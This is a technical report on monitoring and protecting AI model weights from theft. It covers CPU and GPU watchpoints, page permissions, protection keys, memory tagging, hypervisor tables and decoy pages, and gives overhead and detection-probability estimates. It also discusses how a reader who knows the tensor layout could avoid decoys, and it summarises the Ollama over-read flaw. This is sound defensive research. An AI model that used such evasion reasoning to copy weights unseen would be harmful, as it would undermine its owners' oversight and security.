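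PicoXOM shows that debug hardware can guard a whole region continuously with almost no overhead, which is encouraging for a monitor. But the method works only because instruction fetches and data loads are different operations. An inference program reads weights with the same kind of load that a thief would use, and no compiler can move those reads elsewhere. A monitor could follow PicoXOM more closely by guarding a region of decoys or an idle copy that every legitimate tool has been configured to skip.

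The example model is also more than seven million times larger than the 128 KB that the board could protect. Arm's server processors allow much larger ranges, but Shen and colleagues didn't test them. They assumed that the application was faulty rather than malicious, and they excluded physical attacks.

Richter and colleagues describe work by Jang and others, who let an application lock and unlock regions of memory through a system call that controls watchpoints. A weight monitor could do the same with an idle copy of the weights in host memory. The loading program would unlock the region, fill it with the weights, send them to the accelerators and lock the region again. Any legitimate tool that later needed to read the copy would have to request an unlock, which would leave a record to compare with approved jobs.

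### Testing which instruction made the access

DeTRAP lets some code access a memory region while trapping the same access by other code. It uses this to protect return addresses, which record where a program should continue after a function finishes. Attackers often overwrite these addresses to take control of a program. DeTRAP keeps a copy of each one in a separate area called a shadow stack, which only a small amount of trusted code can write to.

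Two chained RISC-V triggers enforce the rule. One matches if the program counter is in the untrusted code, the other matches if the instruction writes to the protected region, and the processor raises an exception only if both match. A separate third trigger watches the last slot of the shadow stack in case the stack fills up.

A region normally needs two comparisons, one for each end, but the chips allow only two triggers in a chain. Richter and colleagues solved this by arranging memory so that each region extends to the top or bottom of the address space, so one comparison is enough for each. For example, if the protected region extends to the bottom, any write below its upper end must be inside it.

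A weight monitor could use the same chain for loads instead of stores. The owner would put the weights at one end of the address space and the approved code at the other, and the processor would trap whenever code outside the approved region tried to load from the weights. This would implement part of the reader rule in hardware, and approved reads would cause no exception or delay. Nobody appears to have built such a system for weights.

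The approved region would have to be small and carefully chosen. The trigger tests where an instruction is, so if the region contains a general copying function, any code in the program that calls it will pass the test. DeTRAP has a similar problem with its trusted code, so it restricts where indirect calls can land and scans the finished program for instructions that could change the debug registers. Both measures would be harder to apply to the serving software for a large model, which is much bigger than the microcontroller programs DeTRAP was built for and often loads libraries while running.

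Richter and colleagues also found that the chain didn't work properly on the processor they used, an open design called Rocket, although the settings listed the combination as supported when software read them back. Rocket handles several instructions at once, each at a different stage. It compared the program counter at the first stage and the memory address several stages later, so at any moment the two comparisons concerned different instructions. They fixed this by carrying the result of the first comparison along with the instruction, which made the core's pipeline 0.14% larger.

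DeTRAP slowed 112 benchmark programs by 1.1% on average and 20.1% at worst, and increased their code size by 4.5% on average. The DeTRAP team compiled each program with 100 different memory layouts and compared the fastest versions, because layout alone could change the running time by 1% or more. PicoXOM's average slowdown of 0.33% is smaller than that effect, and 13 of its test programs ran slightly faster. The two teams used different processors, but the comparison suggests treating PicoXOM's figure as close to zero rather than as an exact measurement.

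DeTRAP handles a single application on a single core, with no operating system. An inference server has many cores and processes, and each hardware thread needs its own copy of the triggers. The program counter also holds a virtual address, so another process could have unrelated code at the same address as the approved code. The monitor would need RISC-V's optional check of which process is running, or would have to change the triggers at every process switch.

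### Watchpoints on accelerators

The CPU's debug registers don't detect an accelerator's reads of its own memory, but AMD's accelerators have their own watchpoints. Jonathan Kim of AMD wrote a Linux driver patch to support them, which his colleague Kuehling (2023) approved in *[PATCH 27/33] drm/amdkfd*. The patch lets a debugger choose an address and receive an exception when a shader (a program running on the GPU's computing units) reads or writes there. Atomic operations, which read and change a value in a single step, also trigger the exception.

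Each device has four watchpoints. Shachar's earlier version of the feature, in *drm/amdkfd*, supported single addresses and ranges, with separate modes for reads, writes and any access. In Kim's version, the debugger supplies a mask with the address, so one watchpoint can match a block of memory. The driver drops the lowest six bits of the mask on some generations of chip and the lowest seven on others, which suggests that the smallest block is 64 or 128 bytes. The mask has 32 bits, so a block can't exceed 4 GiB. Even if the hardware allows that maximum, four watchpoints would cover only about 17 GB, or 14% of an accelerator's share of the example model.

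To set a watchpoint, the debugger attaches to a process and sends a request to the driver. The driver looks for a free slot and returns an error if all four are in use. On some chips, it then briefly takes the queued work off the GPU, writes the address and mask, and restores the queues. When debugging ends, the driver clears all of the process's watchpoints. A monitor using this interface would therefore have to stay attached to the serving program as its debugger for as long as the model runs.

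A successful request doesn't prove that the watchpoint is on. In the code that Kuehling reviewed, the driver releases the watchpoint if the last set-up step fails, but still reports success. Rocket's misleading settings and RISC-V's silent substitutions create similar uncertainty, so the only convincing check is to read the watched address deliberately and see whether the exception arrives.

A GPU watchpoint would be more useful on a decoy in accelerator memory than on the weights, because a running model reads its weights so often. A program that copied the whole memory with ordinary shader loads would trigger it. But Kim describes the feature in terms of shader operations, so nothing in the patch suggests that it would detect a transfer by the accelerator's copy engine.

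It is less clear what NVIDIA's accelerators offer. CUDA-GDB, NVIDIA's command-line debugger, has long supported watchpoints in CPU code but not in GPU code. The chips may still contain suitable hardware that the debugger doesn't use, so an owner would need to confirm this with NVIDIA before planning a monitor around GPU watchpoints.

### Designs without a fixed limit

Researchers have also proposed hardware that would remove the limit on the number of watchpoints. iWatcher, from 2004, adds two flags to each word in the processor's caches, one for reads and one for writes. When a program accesses a flagged word, the processor runs a checking function the programmer has attached to that location. A separate table stores the flags of words that leave the cache, and another covers large regions without flagging every word in them.

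In 2012, Joseph Greathouse and colleagues proposed keeping the watchpoints in main memory, where there is room for as many as a program needs. Checking main memory on every load would be slow, so their design adds two small caches to the chip, one for maps of scattered watchpoints and one for long continuous ranges. Even for the example model, a map with one bit for each 64-byte block would take up only about 2 GB, and a single range entry could cover the entire terabyte.

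Greathouse and colleagues wanted a general mechanism to speed up many kinds of software analysis, partly because they thought chipmakers would be more likely to adopt it than single-purpose hardware. No mainstream processor appears to have adopted either design. The small numbers of triggers that Richter and colleagues found in 2024 also suggest that chipmakers still treat watchpoints as a modest debugging aid.

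SafeMem (2005) set watchpoints without new hardware by using the memory's error-correction bits. Server memory stores a short code with each block of data so that the memory controller can detect and repair errors. To watch a block, SafeMem briefly turned off error correction, changed the data so that it no longer matched its code, and turned error correction back on. The next read of that block from the memory chip caused an error that the controller couldn't repair. SafeMem's handler recognised the deliberate change and treated the error as a watchpoint hit.

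This method has an unusual advantage for weights because the memory controller checks the code whenever it reads the block, regardless of the virtual address, so a second mapping of the same memory doesn't avoid the check. But by the time the error arises, the hardware may no longer be able to identify which program asked for the data. A read that finds the data in the CPU's cache never reaches the controller, so the monitor has to clear the block from the cache first. Servers also scan their memory for errors in the background, which would set off the watchpoint unless the monitor suspended the scans. No commercial product seems to use error-correction bits in this way, and a server's operator may be reluctant to create uncorrectable memory errors on purpose, since they normally indicate failing hardware.

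The closest commercial equivalent to these designs is probably memory tagging, which Arm includes in some of its recent processors. It attaches a four-bit tag to every 16 bytes of memory and puts a matching tag in each pointer to that memory. The processor can raise a fault if the two tags differ. A program could tag all of its weights in host memory this way, however many there are. But there are only 16 possible tags, so a pointer with a random tag would match once in 16 attempts on average. The check also doesn't apply to a program that maps the same memory with tagging turned off.

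## Guarding weights with page permissions

Watchpoints run out quickly because each one needs a register. Page permissions don't have this limit, since every page already has an entry in the page table. The kernel could forbid access to a single page of the example model or to all 244 million. But a permission applies to a whole page, usually 4 KiB, so a trap meant for one weight also fires when a program reads any of the 4,095 others on that page. Each permitted access to a guarded page takes far longer than a normal read because the kernel has to handle it.

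### One guarded access, step by step

Suppose the kernel has to guard the same eight weights as before, at virtual address 7F3A40123A48, in the page that starts at 7F3A40123000. Ordinary x86 page tables have no bit that forbids reading, so the kernel has to use another bit. It can mark the page as absent while keeping its contents in memory, or reserve the page for the kernel. In *You Can Run but You Can't Read* (2014), Backes, Holz and colleagues used the first method on Linux and the second on Windows to hide program code from attackers.

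The kernel also has to remove the old entry from the translation lookaside buffer of every core that might hold a copy. A core that kept the old entry could go on reading the page without causing a fault.

When a program tries to load the weights, the CPU finds the changed entry and raises a page fault before the program receives any data. The handler gets the exact address of the load instruction, which an x86 watchpoint doesn't provide. It also gets an error code that shows whether the access was a read or a write, whether it was a data access or an instruction fetch, and whether it came from an ordinary program or the kernel.

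The handler first checks whether the address is in a guarded page. If it is, the handler records the process, instruction and time, then applies the owner's rule. It can refuse the read by ending the program. Allowing the read takes more work, because the program would hit the same fault again if the page stayed guarded.

1. The handler makes the page readable and sets the trap flag, a processor setting that raises an exception after each instruction.
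2. The program runs the load again and receives the eight weights.
3. The trap flag stops the program straight afterwards. The kernel guards the page again, removes the readable entry from the lookaside buffers and clears the flag.
4. The program continues with its next instruction.

Each permitted read therefore causes two exceptions. If the handler skipped the single step and left the page readable, it would catch only the first read.

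Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues timed this cycle on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700, using the debugger GDB and Drakvuf, an analysis tool that works from the hypervisor. With GDB, 200,000 guarded accesses took between 203 and 375 seconds, or about 1 to 1.9 milliseconds each. With Drakvuf, they took 11.4 to 12.7 seconds, or about 60 microseconds each. These figures include the test programs' own running time and leave out one program that rarely touched its guarded page. The researchers had turned off the processor's security mitigations, which can slow switches into the kernel, so a production server might take longer.

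GDB is slower because it runs as a separate process. For every fault, the kernel has to wake the debugger, which makes the debugged program call a system function to change the page permissions. The debugger then steps through one instruction and changes the permissions back. A monitor inside the kernel could avoid most of the switches between processes.

### The gap while a page is open

All threads of a process normally share one page table, so when the handler opens a page for one thread, the others can read it too until the kernel guards it again. If a thread on another core reads the page during this gap, it causes no fault, so the read isn't recorded. A single thread can copy 10 GB per second, which is a 4 KiB page every 0.4 microseconds. Drakvuf's cycle is about 150 times longer, although the page is open for only part of it.

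The simplest way to close the gap is to stop all the other threads while one completes its read, but that would waste a lot of processing time on a server with dozens of busy threads. The handler could instead perform the load itself. It would read the weights through a private mapping, put them in the program's register and advance the program to the next instruction, so the page would never open. The handler would need code to imitate every kind of load the program uses, including the wide vector instructions common in numerical software.

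The kernel could also give the faulting thread its own page table. Each core has a register that holds the address of the top-level table it is using, so two cores can run the same program with different permissions. The page would be readable in the faulting thread's version and stay guarded in the version the other threads use. Page tables form a tree, and the kernel needs to copy only the four tables on the path to that page, which take up 16 KiB in total. The two versions can share the rest. Standard Linux gives all threads of a process the same table, so the owner would have to modify the kernel.

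A hypervisor can do much the same with the tables that translate a guest's physical addresses. It prepares one version of the tables with the page guarded and another with the page open, then switches only the virtual processor that faulted to the open version.

### Guarding the space beside the weights

Legitimate programs have no reason to touch a guard page next to the weights, unlike the pages that hold the weights themselves. The handler therefore never has to open the guard page, and the page adds no overhead during normal operation. It catches programs that read past the end of a neighbouring buffer. Operating systems commonly put guard pages next to each thread's stack for the same reason.

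Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert its weights to a different number format. The file lists the number of weights in each block, and Ollama read that many without checking that the file contained them. If the number was too high, Ollama read past the end of the buffer holding the data and copied whatever came next in memory into the new model file. An attacker could then make Ollama upload that file to a server they chose.

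In Cyera's demonstration, the file claimed one million weights but contained only a fraction of that data. At two bytes per weight, the program would read 2 MB, or nearly 500 pages of 4 KB each. A guard page directly after the buffer would have caused a fault as soon as the read crossed into it. But if the buffer had ended partway through a page, the program could still have read up to 4,095 bytes past its end before faulting. An allocator can avoid this by placing the end of the buffer at a page boundary, which wastes some space at the start.

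The leaked data included users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables, which can contain access keys. Cyera doesn't report that anyone stole weights this way, so the case supports using guard pages against over-reads in AI software but provides little evidence about weight theft. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw by checking the stated size against the real one before converting anything.

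A program that already knows where the weights are can read them from first to last without touching the guard page beside them. Only permissions on the weights, or on decoys placed among them, can catch such a read. Permissions on the weights also affect the program that serves the model, and this causes most of the overhead.

### A moving window of readable pages

XnR, short for "execute-no-read", shows how a system can guard pages that a program uses all the time. Backes and colleagues built it for the same purpose as PicoXOM, to stop programs from reading code as data. The kernel keeps only the last n code pages the program used accessible and marks the rest as absent. When the program jumps to an absent page, the error code identifies the fault as an instruction fetch. The handler then makes the new page accessible and marks the oldest of the n accessible pages as absent. If the fault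 came from a load instruction that tried to read code, the handler ends the program.

On a machine with an Intel Core i7-3770 processor, XnR slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 2.2% on average with two pages open. The Windows version, which the researchers tested on another machine, caused a slowdown of 3.4% with four pages open and 8.4% with two.

Some ordinary programs read their own code. On Linux, the cause was a file header that the linker had stored alongside the instructions. The researchers moved it, and all 352 command-line programs they tried then ran without a false alarm. They couldn't rebuild the Windows system libraries, so they used a counter on Windows. Each read of code raises the counter, the first legitimate use of each code page lowers it, and XnR ends the program only if the counter passes a threshold. A weight monitor could tolerate occasional stray reads by trusted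 tools in the same way, though a thief could then read a few pages before triggering the alarm.

XnR can't detect reads of the pages in the window, so with two small pages open, 8 KiB of code is exposed at any moment. The researchers considered this enough protection, but *No-execute-after-read* (Werner, Otterness and colleagues, 2016) reported that XnR doesn't stop the attacks it was designed for. The paper proposed letting programs read code but preventing any code that has been read from running afterwards. *Heisenbyte* (2015) similarly scrambles code as soon as a program reads it. These methods work because the attacker needs to run the original code later. Someone stealing weights needs only the copy, so spoiling the original afterwards wouldn't help.

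The window also suits code much better than weights. Programs tend to stay within a few pages of code for thousands of instructions, so most instructions run from a page that is already open. In the XnR tests, a compression program caused about 400 page faults a second and a Perl interpreter about 500. A dense model, however, reads all its weights at every step, in roughly the same order. By the time the next step returns to a page, that page has dropped out of a small window and been closed, so reading it causes another fault. Enlarging the window doesn't help until it holds the whole model, which would leave all the weights unguarded.

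With 2 MiB pages, the example model would cause 24 million faults a second. If each fault took 10 microseconds to handle, roughly as long as in XnR, the kernel would need about four minutes to handle the faults from each second of service.

Page permissions are better suited to an idle copy of the weights in host memory, because the kernel can keep every page closed. If an approved tool later copied all of the weights, each page would fault once. With 2 MiB pages, the faults would add about five seconds to a copy that takes 20 seconds at 50 GB per second. With 4 KiB pages, they would add about 41 minutes, so the monitor would need a way to open the whole region for an approved job.

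### Allowing one reader and refusing another

Guarding weights in constant use is practical only if the hardware lets the inference program read them without a fault. Ordinary page tables can already give the inference program access that other processes lack, because each process has its own table. A process whose table has no entry for the weights can't read them or trigger a fault on a guarded page. It must first request that the kernel map or copy the memory, and the monitor would record that request instead of a page fault. Thistle's kernel module, for example, checks the signature when a program requests to map the weights, but doesn't check the reads that follow. Thistle labels its usage example hypothetical.

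Linux can also pass page faults to an ordinary program through an interface called userfaultfd. The monitor could then run as a separate process and apply the owner's rule without custom kernel code. The established modes report accesses to missing pages and writes to protected ones, so they don't catch repeated reads of weights that are already in memory. Shutsemau (2026), in *[PATCH v10 00/15] userfaultfd*, proposes a mode that would. According to *[PATCH v9 09/15] userfaultfd*, it sends a notification for every read or write in a protected range. Shutsemau, who works at Meta, wants to help virtual machine managers find rarely used memory and move it to cheaper storage, but the mechanism would also suit an idle copy of the weights.

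The draft manual in *[PATCH v7 15/15] Documentation/userfaultfd* describes the new mode as faster than the older method, in which a program removes all permissions from a page and catches the resulting signal. The mode was still a proposal in July 2026. It works through the page table of one process, so opening a page for one thread still opens it for the other threads in that process.

#### Protection keys

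Many recent Intel and AMD server processors offer protection keys, which can give threads different access to the same page. Each page-table entry holds a four-bit key number, so software can sort pages into 16 groups. Each hardware thread has a register with two bits for every key, one to block all access to the group and one to block only writes. The serving program could give the weights key 5, for instance, and block access to that group everywhere except inside the inference code. A load from any other code would cause a page fault, and the error code would show that a protection key blocked the load.

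Changing the register takes one instruction and typically tens of processor cycles, or around 10 nanoseconds. The kernel doesn't have to change the page table or clear any lookaside buffers, so Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues expect keys to make this kind of monitoring more efficient. Keys also avoid the gap between threads, because each thread has its own settings.

However, any code in the process can run the instruction that changes the register. So protection keys would catch an over-read or a careless plug-in, but would not reliably stop malicious code inside the serving program. The owner could scan the program for unexpected copies of the instruction, much as DeTRAP does for changes to the debug registers.

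#### Memory tagging

Memory tagging has the finest resolution of these mechanisms because each 16 bytes of memory has a tag, which the pointer's tag must match. In synchronous mode, a mismatch causes a fault before the load completes, and the handler receives the address. Asynchronous mode is faster, but the processor records only that a mismatch occurred, and the kernel detects it later without the address. Tags for the whole example model would take about 31 GB.

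Tagging distinguishes readers by the pointer they use, so the inference code could read at nearly full speed. But any code in the process that gets the pointer also passes the check, so tags are better at catching errors than deliberate theft.

#### The hypervisor's tables

A hypervisor's second-level tables control access to the guest's physical pages. A guard there catches reads through any virtual address in the virtual machine, including reads by the guest's own kernel. Intel's version has separate bits for reading, writing and executing, so the hypervisor can block reads without marking the page as absent. The fault goes directly to the hypervisor, which matters if an attacker controls the guest. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can still remove the guard.

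The hypervisor can observe physical pages and devices, but not the guest's processes directly. To allow only the inference process, it must identify which process is running, for example by intercepting the guest whenever it switches page tables. If each interception took as long as one of Drakvuf's guarded accesses, 100 switches a second would use 0.6% of one core's time. Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues point to a faster option on Intel processors, the VMFUNC instruction, which lets a guest switch between prepared tables without leaving the virtual machine. The owner would have to ensure that unapproved code couldn't use it to switch to the table that allows access to the weights.

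A hypervisor can also use second-level tables to show different contents to different readers. *Virtual Breakpoints for x86/64* (Price, 2019) describes an earlier system, Overshadow, which showed a program its own memory normally but showed the operating system an encrypted version. Protecting weights this way would give an unauthorised reader useless data, and the hypervisor could still record the attempt. Price thinks Overshadow's method is probably too slow for modern systems because it relied on an older way of virtualising page tables.

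#### Virtual Breakpoints

Price's own proposal would change the processor to combine the reach of page tables with the precision of watchpoints. It adds a "breakpoint bit" to each page-table entry. If the bit is on, a "buddy frame" directly follows the page in physical memory. Each byte of data has a control byte at the same position in the buddy frame that specifies whether to trap reads, writes or execution. The processor finds the control byte by adding the page size to the data's physical address. If the control byte is set to trap that type of access, the processor raises an exception before the instruction runs.

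Software could then watch individual weights on any number of pages, without false alarms from other data on the same page. Watching one weight on each of 10,000 small pages would take an extra 41 MB of memory, and covering the whole example model would take an extra terabyte. Each access to a page with a buddy frame would also need another memory lookup. Because the bit is in the page table, the inference process could have an entry with the bit turned off, although Price doesn't discuss this use. Price outlined a test version in an emulator but presented no working prototype or measurements, and no processor maker appears to have adopted the design.

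| Mechanism | Smallest guarded unit | Cost | What it can tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page tables | 4 KiB | 8 to 13 µs per fault with XnR (Core i7-3770), 1 to 1.9 ms per guarded access with GDB (Core i7-8700) | Processes, and threads only with a modified kernel |
| userfaultfd with the proposed mode | 4 KiB | A fault and a notification to the monitor, unmeasured | Processes |
| Protection keys | 4 KiB, in up to 16 groups | About 10 ns to open or close a group, and a page fault for each forbidden access | Threads |
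| Memory tagging | 16 bytes | A small delay on checked accesses, and a fault for each mismatch | Pointers with the right or wrong tag |
| Second-level tables | 4 KiB | About 60 µs per guarded access with Drakvuf (Core i7-8700) | Virtual machines or virtual processors, and processes if the hypervisor tracks them |
| Virtual Breakpoints (proposed) | 1 byte | An extra memory lookup on guarded pages, unmeasured | Possibly processes |

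### What guarded pages would cost the example model

CPU page permissions don't apply when an accelerator reads its own memory. To estimate the cost of guarding weights in use, suppose that the inference program's reads go through guarded pages anyway, and that each fault costs as much as it does on a CPU. At 50 steps a second, a step takes 20 milliseconds. If N pages are guarded against every reader, each page faults once per step and handling a fault takes c milliseconds, the share of throughput lost is

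N × c / (20 + N × c)

One fault per page is a generous assumption. It means the handler leaves each page open after the first read and closes it again at the end of the step.

| Pages guarded against every reader | Faults per second at full speed | Loss at 10 µs per fault | Loss at 60 µs | Loss at 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 23% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 83% | 97% | 99.8% |

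Guarding 10,000 pages covers only 41 MB, or 0.004% of the model, with 4 KiB pages, and 2.1% with 2 MiB pages. If the guarded pages were spread evenly over the eight accelerators and each handled its own faults in parallel, the loss for 10,000 pages at 10 microseconds per fault would fall from 83% to 38%, which is still far too high for a commercial service.

If the model reads the guarded pages evenly throughout each step, this low-overhead handler leaves each page open, and so unguarded, for half the time on average. A handler that single-stepped the processor would close the page after every instruction, but if each load fetched 64 bytes, one small page would cause 64 faults per model step. At 60 microseconds per fault, guarding that page alone would reduce throughput by 16%.

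The time spent on faults may also understate the total slowdown. In the XnR tests with four pages open, extra page faults took about 0.2% of the compression program's time, close to the measured slowdown of 0.3%. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for the Perl interpreter, which ran 7% slower. The fault counts come from a two-second sample that may not have been typical, but closing pages also forces the processor to look up their address translations again, which could add time beyond the faults themselves.

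If the inference process is exempt, normal serving causes no faults on the guarded weights, whether the owner guards one page or 10,000. Any slowdown then depends on other processes that read the weights. With 10,000 guarded pages, an approved tool that copied all the weights would cause 10,000 faults. At 60 microseconds each, they would add 0.6 seconds to the job. Guarding every 2 MiB page would add about 29 seconds. A thief's copy would cause the same faults, and the first one would be enough to raise an alarm.

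Exempting the inference code with protection keys would also take little processor time. If 128 threads each opened and closed access to the weights once per step, they would change the register 12,800 times a second, which would take about 0.1 milliseconds of processor time in total.

Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues also found in their benchmarks that page faults are too slow for most monitoring and work best when a program rarely touches the guarded page. In most of their tests, a program rewritten to check every memory access in software ran faster than one monitored through page faults. For weights, this favours guarding decoys and idle copies, or exempting the inference program completely.

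### Page permissions on accelerators

Software can already use an accelerator's page tables to block access. On NVIDIA's chips, a program can reserve a range of addresses, map memory to only part of it, and set whether an accelerator may read or write each mapped part. These permissions usually apply to blocks of 2 MiB, so they are coarser than those on the CPU. AMD's Linux driver has separate permissions for reading, writing and executing.

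An owner could leave an inaccessible range next to the weights in accelerator memory. If a program on the accelerator read into this range, it would cause a fault, and the driver would normally log the error and end all of that process's work on the device. This would reveal the read, but it would also interrupt the service, even if the alarm were false.

Some accelerators can instead pause an access that causes a fault and retry it later. NVIDIA uses this to move data between host and accelerator memory when a program first needs it, and some of AMD's data-centre chips have a similar feature. In principle, a monitor could use the pause to check who is reading before opening the page. But the maker's driver handles these faults, and there seems to be no documented way for an owner to approve or refuse each one. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver, so a large laboratory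 could try to add this itself. Each fault typically takes tens of microseconds and can hold up thousands of threads, so guarding weights in constant use would be at least as impractical as on a CPU.

Accelerators can separate processes because each process has its own address space on the device. Within a process, the inference code and any other program the process starts on the accelerator share the same permissions, and neither NVIDIA nor AMD appears to document an equivalent of protection keys. The driver can also map the memory that holds the weights into another process, or have the copy engine read it by physical address. A guard in the inference process's page table wouldn't detect either read.

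## Placing decoy pages and calculating the chance of detection

A guard on the weights needs an exception for the inference program, which reads them at every step. The model's calculations never use decoy pages, so a guard on those pages doesn't need this exception and raises far fewer false alarms. A single weight in a dense model gets about 1.58 billion legitimate reads a year. A decoy gets 52 if its only legitimate reader is a checkpointing tool that copies all memory once a week, and an engineer can compare each of those reads with the list of approved jobs. If the tool skips the decoys, they get no legitimate reads.

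Security researchers call a decoy resource a honeypot. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats, explains that a honeypot has no production use, so any activity on it is suspect. The game publisher Valve set a similar trap for cheating software that read hidden data from its game Dota 2. It added a section of data that normal play never read but the cheats could, then banned the 40,000 accounts that read it, according to Silicon Republic's *Valve uses ‘honeypot’ trap to ban 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (2023). Game Developer reported that Valve said the trap gave it "extremely high confidence" in every ban. But Valve already knew how the cheats worked and could place the decoy where they would read it, while the owner of a model has to place decoys without knowing how a thief will read the memory.

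### Where decoys can go

The inference program uses the starting address and size of each weight matrix to calculate every address it reads, so it does not need to read a page that holds no part of a matrix. However, some numerical routines load a full block at the edge of a matrix and discard the excess. This extra read would trigger a decoy placed right beside the matrix, so the owner should leave unguarded padding between each decoy and the nearest matrix. Processors also fetch data before a program requests it, but they normally drop such a fetch without a fault if the page is guarded.

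R2C (Berlakovich and Brunthaler, 2023) is a close precedent. This compiler protects programs against attackers who can read their memory and look for pointers, the stored addresses that lead from one piece of data to another. It mixes false pointers with the real ones, and an attacker who follows a false pointer reaches a guard page and causes a fault.

R2C creates these pages when the program starts by reserving page-sized blocks, releasing all but a random few, and removing read permission from those it keeps. Because R2C never releases these blocks, the memory allocator can't give them to another part of the program. A loading program could do the same while reserving space for the weights.

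The false pointers slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 2% on average and 5% at most, mainly because programs had to keep writing them to memory. Decoys among weights wouldn't need these repeated writes. R2C as a whole roughly doubled the memory use of two web servers, and the guard pages caused about 55% of the increase. In a large model like the example, 64 decoys of 2 MiB each would take up only 134 MB, or 0.013% of the size of the weights.

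A decoy also has to blend in with the pages around it. Jain and colleagues found that the default memory allocator placed successive layers at equal distances, so an extra page between two of them would break the pattern. Irregular gaps throughout the model, or a shuffled layer order, would make decoys harder to spot.

### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose that the owner scatters k decoys at random among the weights, and that a reader who can't tell them apart reads a fraction f of all the pages. The reader misses any given decoy with probability 1 − f, and misses all k with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of hitting at least one decoy is therefore

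1 − (1 − f)^k

For the example model, this gives the following results.

| Decoys | 1 GB read (f = 0.1%) | 10 GB read (f = 1%) | 50 GB read (f = 5%) | 125 GB read (f = 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% | 56% | 88% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47% | 96% | 99.98% |
| 459 | 37% | 99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A reader who sweeps through all the pages is certain to hit a decoy, even if there is only one.

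*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) uses the same mathematics to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. The customer asks for proof that the company holds a random sample of blocks. If the company has lost 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, a sample of 460 reveals the loss with over 99% probability. Decoys correspond to the sampled blocks, and the pages a thief reads correspond to the lost ones.

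The formula treats each decoy as an independent chance of detection, which slightly understates the overall probability because no two decoys can be on the same page. Ateniese and colleagues give bounds on the exact value. For 64 decoys among the example model's 477,000 large pages, the difference is less than 0.01 percentage points. The probability depends on the number of decoys and the fraction of pages read, but hardly at all on the size of the model.

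If the owner places the decoys at random, which pages the thief copies doesn't affect the chance of detection. Copying 10 GB from a single layer has the same 47% chance of hitting one of 64 decoys as copying 10 GB from all over the model.

Owners can improve the chance of detection by dividing the memory into 64 equal sections and putting one decoy at a random position in each. Any unbroken copy of 31.25 GB or more then contains a whole section, and therefore a decoy. An unbroken copy of 10 GB has a 54% to 64% chance of hitting a decoy, depending on where it starts. For scattered reads, the chance is at least what the formula gives.

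With 64 randomly placed decoys, a program that copies the weights from start to finish reaches the first decoy after about 15 GB on average. At 50 GB per second, this takes 0.3 seconds. Spreading the copy over many days doesn't help the thief much. If the thief read a different 1% of the pages each night, the chance of an alarm would reach 99% by the seventh night.

Small reads are the most likely to go undetected, but 1% of a model's weights doesn't make a working model. Ateniese and colleagues had a harder problem because losing even one block can ruin a file. They had to add error-correcting codes so that the customer could repair losses too small for sampling to find.

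### Readers who know the layout

All these figures assume that the reader can't tell decoys from weights. But a reader with a list of tensor addresses (a tensor is a block of numbers, such as a weight matrix) can copy every weight without touching a decoy. The chance of detection is then zero, no matter how many decoys there are.

Several programs and people normally have access to this list. The serving program needs it to run the model, and Oygenblik and colleagues' forensic tool found the same information in the program's objects in host memory. Loading, checkpointing and interpretability tools use it too. Administrators and anyone allowed to attach a debugger can get it from the serving program's memory. Other code in the same process, such as a plug-in, may be able to look it up directly.

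Decoys are more likely to catch programs that read memory without consulting the list. These include a faulty program that reads past the end of a buffer, as in the Ollama flaw, and a general-purpose tool that copies all of a process's memory. Outsiders who read raw memory through another machine or a probe on the bus usually lack the list too, but their reads bypass page permissions and so don't cause a fault.

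The owner doesn't have to keep the existence of decoys secret. *WebMaze* (2026) describes decoy pages in web applications that mislead scanners driven by language models. Telling the scanners that decoys existed made little difference to how many decoys they visited. Two of the scanners visited more than 85% of the decoys even when instructed to avoid them. However, the scanners couldn't reliably tell which pages were genuine, whereas a tensor list identifies all the genuine weights.

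### Moving decoys and adding false entries

Moving the decoys every few minutes would help against a thief with an old map of the guarded pages, but not against one with a tensor list, which stays correct wherever the decoys go.

Moving decoys can even make the real data easier to find. R2C also hides return addresses among false ones, and each place in the program that calls a function keeps the same set of false addresses every time. Berlakovich and Brunthaler explain that if the false addresses changed, an attacker could identify the real one from just two observations, because only the real one would stay the same. Similarly, if the owner moves only the decoys, an attacker can find the weights by looking for the pages that never move.

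R2C's false pointers suggest adding false entries to the tensor list instead. The serving program could keep records that look like ordinary layers but point to decoy pages. A thief who copied every tensor on the list would set off the alarm.

The inference code would still have to skip the false entries, so someone who could follow that code could identify them. Berlakovich and Brunthaler had a similar problem because R2C needs its own list of false pointers. An attacker who found the list could have compared it with the pointers elsewhere in memory. They moved the list to a less predictable place and left other false pointers near the one that leads to it. This makes the list harder to find for an attacker who can read only parts of the program's memory, but it does much less against an administrator, who can read all of it and observe the program as it runs.

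### Guarding a changing sample of weights

A thief can't use the tensor list to avoid traps on real weights, because the thief needs those weights. The owner could choose a random sample of the pages that hold them and trap any read of those pages by a process other than the inference program. If the sample contains g pages, an unapproved process that reads a fraction f of the weights hits at least one sampled page with probability 1 − (1 − f)^g. The formula is the same as for decoys, but it holds even if the thief knows the full layout, as long as the thief doesn't know which pages are in the sample.

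If the sample never changed, someone who learned which pages it contained could skip them when copying the weights. With 64 guarded pages of 2 MiB, the copy would lack only 0.013% of the weights and might still work fairly well. Changing the sample regularly makes such knowledge outdated.

But this also means that a slow copy is no longer certain to hit a guarded page. If a thief copies the model in many short sessions and the owner changes the sample between them, the chance of missing every guarded page is about e^(−g), where g is the number of guarded pages and e is roughly 2.718. That chance is 1.8% with four pages and negligible with 64. The same calculation applies to watchpoints, so four of them placed on randomly chosen weights and moved between sessions would miss about one complete copy in 55. These calculations assume that every read goes through an address the trap covers.

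If the inference program can read the pages without a fault, the owner could in principle guard all of them. Guarding only a sample mainly saves time when an approved tool copies the weights. At 60 microseconds per fault, 64 guarded pages would add about 4 milliseconds to a full copy, compared with 29 seconds if every 2 MiB page were guarded. Changing the sample also takes a little time, because the kernel has to clear old address translations from the processor's cores.

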